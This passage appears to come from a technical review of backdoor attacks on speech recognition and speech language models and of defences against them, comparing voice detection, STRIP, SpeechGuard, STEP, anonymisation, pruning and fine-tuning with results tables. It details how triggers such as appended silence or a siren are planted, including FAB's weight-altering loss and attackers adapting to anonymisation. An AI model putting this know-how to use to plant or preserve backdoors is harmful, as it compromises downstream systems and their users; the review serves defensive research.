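Stricter detector settings removed more triggers but also more speech. Whisper's word error rate on the 70 test recordings was about 1% without the detector, 4% with the settings that Bartolini and colleagues recommend, which stopped most of the attacks, and as much as 9.5% with stricter ones. A voice detector doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since one made Whisper more accurate on clean English in the tests of invented text described earlier. The strict threshold here may have deleted quiet parts of words.

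### Triggers made of silence

Silence at the end of a clip can also be a trigger. In *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023) added 600 samples, about 0.04 seconds, to the end of training clips and relabelled the clips as a chosen speaker. The added samples were either all zeros (digital silence) or a copy of part of the clip. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on two speaker identification models.

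Ye and colleagues report that neither Silero nor a second voice detector could identify the added samples. Their evidence is a plot of the detectors' output for two recordings, and they don't give an attack success rate after trimming. Bartolini and colleagues object that the paper hardly describes the detectors' settings, and they assume these were the defaults. Tuning made a large difference in their own tests, so they argue that this evidence isn't enough to dismiss voice detection.

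That is a fair criticism, but tuning may help less with this trigger. It lasts about as long as one of Silero's chunks and comes straight after speech, where the tuned detector did worst. Turning down the volume leaves digital silence unchanged, and the detector may well score a copied piece of speech as speech. However, this attacker has to edit the audio file, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an attack played through the air would need extra training.

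### Mixing in other recordings

A defence called STRIP, originally for images, looks for a trigger by seeing how the model responds when other material is mixed into the input. If someone says "on" and the defender mixes in recordings of other words, a keyword classifier should become less certain. If the recording contains a trigger that overrides everything else, the classifier keeps giving the attacker's label with high confidence. STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions:

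H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

N is the number of mixtures, and yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i for mixture n. The entropy is 1 bit if the classifier is split evenly between two words, but only 0.08 bits if it gives one word 99% and the other 1%. The defender measures the entropy of recordings known to be clean, sets a threshold that only a few of them fall below, and flags any input whose entropy is below the threshold.

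*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio. With the threshold set to flag 3% of clean inputs, the method missed an average of 3.55% of triggered audio inputs.

Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adapted the mixing step further. (They presented the work at a conference in 2024 and posted the paper online in July 2026.) Simply adding two recordings together can make one drown out the other, so they scale the recording p that they mix into the input x:

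α = √(Σx² / (10^(q/10) × Σp²))

With q set to 10 decibels, the added recording always ends up with a tenth of the input's power. α is 0.63 if the input starts with four times the added recording's energy, and 0.16 if it starts with a quarter of it.

### Cleaning a flagged clip

SpeechGuard tries to remove the trigger from the clips it flags so that the model can still answer. Rejecting those clips would annoy users whenever SpeechGuard made a mistake. It first converts the clip into a grid that shows the energy at each moment and frequency. A small neural network then predicts a mask that keeps the cells where speech is stronger than the trigger and suppresses the others. This works best when the trigger and the speech use different frequencies.

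Xin and Lv tested SpeechGuard on ten words from Speech Commands and on AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits, after poisoning 1% of the training data. The triggers were random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a 6,000 Hz pulse. People can normally hear that frequency, although Xin and Lv describe the pulse as inaudible. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a convolutional classifier and the second is for a recurrent one with attention. They set the threshold to flag 1% of clean clips.

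| Dataset and trigger | Triggered clips missed | Attack success rate after cleaning | Correct word after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, random noise | 0%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 1.2% | 61.1%, 61.2% |
| Speech Commands, environmental sound | 1.5%, 16.1% | 4.1%, 1.5% | 87.0%, 86.4% |
| Speech Commands, pulse | 0.7%, 10.0% | 2.7%, 1.1% | 94.1%, 95.2% |
| Digits, random noise | 0%, 5.9% | 0.8%, 2.9% | 87.0%, 72.7% |
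| Digits, environmental sound | 0%, 11.4% | 6.5%, 0.4% | 91.6%, 93.3% |
| Digits, pulse | 1.5%, 7.3% | 9.4%, 7.1% | 91.3%, 93.1% |

Cleaning disabled nearly all of the triggers, but random noise covers so many frequencies that removing it also damaged the speech. Clean clips flagged by mistake are damaged in the same way, and in the worst case, cleaning them lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 60.4%. Since only flagged clips are cleaned, the overall loss would be about 1.8 percentage points if the system flagged 5% of clean clips.

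It is less clear how a defender would train the cleaning network in practice. Xin and Lv used 100 triggered clips that the detector had caught, and computed the correct mask for each by comparing it with a clean clip, typically one with the same label. Before training, a defender would have to catch 100 such clips and work out what each speaker had really said.

Xin and Lv also tested SpeechGuard only on single words. A full speech recogniser has no short list of labels over which to measure entropy. In the Whisper attack, the trigger adds a command to an otherwise correct transcript, so mixing in other speech would change most of the text but might leave the command in place. A defender could look for a phrase that appears in the transcript of every mixture, but this method still needs testing.

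### Triggers that mixing can hide

STRIP assumes that the trigger will still work after the defender mixes in other speech. *STEP* tested this assumption with seven existing backdoor attacks on a model that identifies 251 audiobook readers. Its proposed detector uses the same kind of mixing, but also makes 11 milder changes to each recording, such as adding a little noise or echo. These changes shouldn't alter the model's answer on ordinary speech, but they can break a delicate trigger, which changes the answer. The detector needs only the model's answers, while STRIP needs its probabilities.

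The table gives each detector's equal error rate, which is the share of triggered clips it misses when its threshold is set to wrongly flag the same share of clean clips.

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Steady tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| High-frequency tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden high sound | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Guitar-style effects | 19.0% | 8.1% |
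| Emotional voice | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Room echo | 30.2% | 7.5% |

STRIP was almost perfect at detecting triggers that are sounds added to a recording, but much worse at detecting triggers that change the whole recording. Huang and colleagues also report that their clean-label backdoor, whose trigger differs from clip to clip, resists STRIP.

STEP did better on these difficult triggers, with error rates of 6.8% to 8.5%. Its error rate averaged 4.5% over all seven attacks. When the researchers played triggered clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones, STEP caught every clip on which the attack still worked. On two keyword classifiers of different designs, its average error rate rose to 10.6% and 11.7%.

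Even a false-alarm rate of 4.5% would be high for a busy voice assistant. If one request in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would wrongly flag about 450 ordinary requests for each triggered one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. STEP also runs the model 27 times on each recording, which takes more computation with a large recogniser than with a keyword classifier.

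### Disguising the speaker's voice

When the trigger is a person's own voice, software can change the voice itself, since there is no added sound to remove. Krčo and colleagues tested two kinds of voice anonymisation on backdoors that respond to the voices of the actors Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The other method, ASR-BN, transcribes the words and generates a new recording in a different voice.

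Both defences worked well until Krčo and colleagues simulated an attacker who had prepared for them by adding anonymised clips of the target to the poisoned training data, again with the false transcript. The ranges below cover both actors and two models, Whisper-medium and the speech language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

| Anonymisation | Attack success rate, unprepared attacker | Attack success rate, prepared attacker |
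|---|---|---|
| McAdams | 3.4% to 12.9% | 74.0% to 99.1% |
| ASR-BN | At most 0.6% | 52.6% to 90.5% |

The prepared attack works surprisingly well against ASR-BN, which is supposed to replace the voice entirely. Some trace of the speaker may survive, or the models may have learned to recognise the sound of the anonymiser, since Krčo and colleagues describe adding anonymised clips of the target but not of anyone else. In the second case, the backdoor would also respond to other people's anonymised speech, and users would soon notice. The anonymisation results don't include a false-activation rate for other speakers, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

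### Pruning and clean fine-tuning

Repairing the model avoids having to check every input. One method, pruning, removes neurons that do little on clean speech, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Developers can then fine-tune the model on trusted audio to recover lost accuracy.

Pruning worked poorly in these studies. Ye and colleagues had to remove more than 90% of the neurons in the model's last fully connected layer before their silence backdoor weakened much, and by then ordinary accuracy had also fallen considerably. Huang and colleagues found that under heavy pruning, the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy fell almost together. If the backdoor and normal speech processing use the same neurons, pruning can't remove one without damaging the other.

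Fine-tuning on clean audio seems more promising. It gradually weakened Huang and colleagues' backdoor and almost completely removed the speaker-activated backdoor from Whisper-medium. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on European Parliament recordings (VoxPopuli), celebrity interviews without the target speaker, or interviews that included the target.

| Model and target | Attack success rate before | After parliamentary speech | After interviews without the target | After interviews with the target |
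|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning reliably removes the backdoor only from Whisper, though the paper's introduction makes the claim without that limit. On Qwen, the Watts backdoor disappeared only when the clean data included Watts's own speech. A developer who doesn't know whose voice the attacker targeted can't be sure the clean data includes it and can't test whether the repair worked.

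Replacing the encoder might help when a speech language model is suspected of having a backdoor, and is probably the first repair to try. The emotion backdoor described earlier often still worked when developers reused the poisoned encoder and trained the other parts on clean data. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025), a later version of that study, reports that reusing only the poisoned connector or only the language model's poisoned adapters gave attack success rates of 19.1% and 17.2%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six emotions.

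### FAB, a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning

A stronger attacker can make the backdoor much harder to remove. In FAB, an attack by Yun and colleagues, the attacker downloads a public speech model such as HuBERT, alters its weights without poisoning any training data, and publishes the altered version for other developers to build on. Someone who can only contribute recordings couldn't do this.

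To insert the backdoor, the attacker trains the model on about 115 hours of speech, using each clip both with and without a sound such as a siren. The loss has two parts:

L = 1000 × L_trigger + L_normal

L_trigger pushes the model's internal features for clips with the siren towards one fixed list of numbers, whatever the speaker says. It does this at the fourth of HuBERT's 12 transformer layers, so the later layers receive little useful information. L_normal trains the model to predict hidden sound units in the unaltered clips, as in HuBERT's original training, so that it still works on ordinary speech. The attacker doesn't have the original labels for these units, but can make substitutes by clustering the model's own outputs.

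A recogniser that Yun and colleagues built on the altered HuBERT had a word error rate of 11.4% on ordinary speech, the same as one built on the original. With the siren, the rate rose to 98.4%, compared with 14.4% for the clean recogniser. The backdoor also disrupted eight other tasks, including speaker identification, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 0.7%. However, an attacker using FAB can't make the model produce a chosen wrong answer, such as "unlock the door", because they don't know what the finished system will be used for.

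The siren also worked when played through the air. When Yun and colleagues played the speech and the siren from separate loudspeakers, each a metre from the microphone, the poisoned recogniser's word error rate was 82.7%. An attacker can avoid accidental activation by using a combination of sounds. In one test, a beep followed by a bark raised the rate to 81.9%, but a bark followed by a beep left it at 12.5%.

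The FAB attack still worked after the usual fine-tuning for speech recognition, which used ten hours of transcribed speech. Pruning weakened the attack only by making the model much worse at recognising everyone's speech.

| Share pruned | Word error rate on ordinary speech | Word error rate with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

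Deleting some audio frames before recognition was even less effective. With 40% of the frames deleted, the word error rate on ordinary speech reached 83.2%, and the siren still caused almost total failure.

Only much longer training of the whole model helped. Yun and colleagues increased the number of updates from 25,000 to 80,000 and used four batches of audio per update instead of one, which multiplied the training time by about 12.8. With at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, the word error rate with the siren fell below 20%. Doubling the amount of speech the attacker used to insert the backdoor restored some of its effect when the developer had up to 60 hours of transcribed speech, but not when the developer had much more.

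Eighty hours of transcribed speech is easy to find in English but may be all that is available in a smaller language. Many other tasks have no comparable supply of labelled data. For those tasks, downloading the original model from a trusted publisher and checking that the file is unchanged would be much easier than trying to repair an altered copy.

Yun and colleagues designed FAB to survive later training, while Krčo and colleagues mainly wanted their speaker-activated backdoor to recognise one voice. The different results therefore don't show that one model is inherently easier to repair than another. Someone could try to make a speaker-activated backdoor more durable, so fine-tuning may not keep working on Whisper.

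### The defences compared

| Defence | Triggers tested | Cost to clean accuracy | Trusted data needed | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detection, Bartolini and colleagues | Finger snap, car horn, reversing alarm, hydraulic lift | Word error rate 1% → 4% with recommended settings | None beyond a ready-made detector | No |
| Voice activity detection, Ye and colleagues | Silence or copied audio at the end of a clip | Not reported | None beyond a ready-made detector | They chose a trigger meant to escape detection |
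| SpeechGuard | Random noise, environmental sound, 6,000 Hz pulse | Cleaning lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 36.5 points on wrongly flagged clips | 1,000 clean clips for the threshold, 100 to mix in, and clean matches for 100 triggered clips | No |
| STEP | Seven existing triggers, including echo and emotion | Flags 4.5% of clean clips at the average equal error rate | A set of clean reference clips | No, in the seven main tests |
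| Voice anonymisation, Krčo and colleagues | Two actors' voices | Not reported | None | Yes, and the attack largely recovered |
| Clean fine-tuning, Krčo and colleagues | Two actors' voices | Not reported | Clean speech, including the target's for some models | No |
| Pruning 60%, Yun and colleagues | Siren | Word error rate 11.4% → 23.4% | Clean speech to choose what to prune | No |
| Extensive retraining, Yun and colleagues | Siren | No loss reported, but 12.8 times the training time | At least 80 hours of transcribed speech | Partly: the attacker used twice as much speech |
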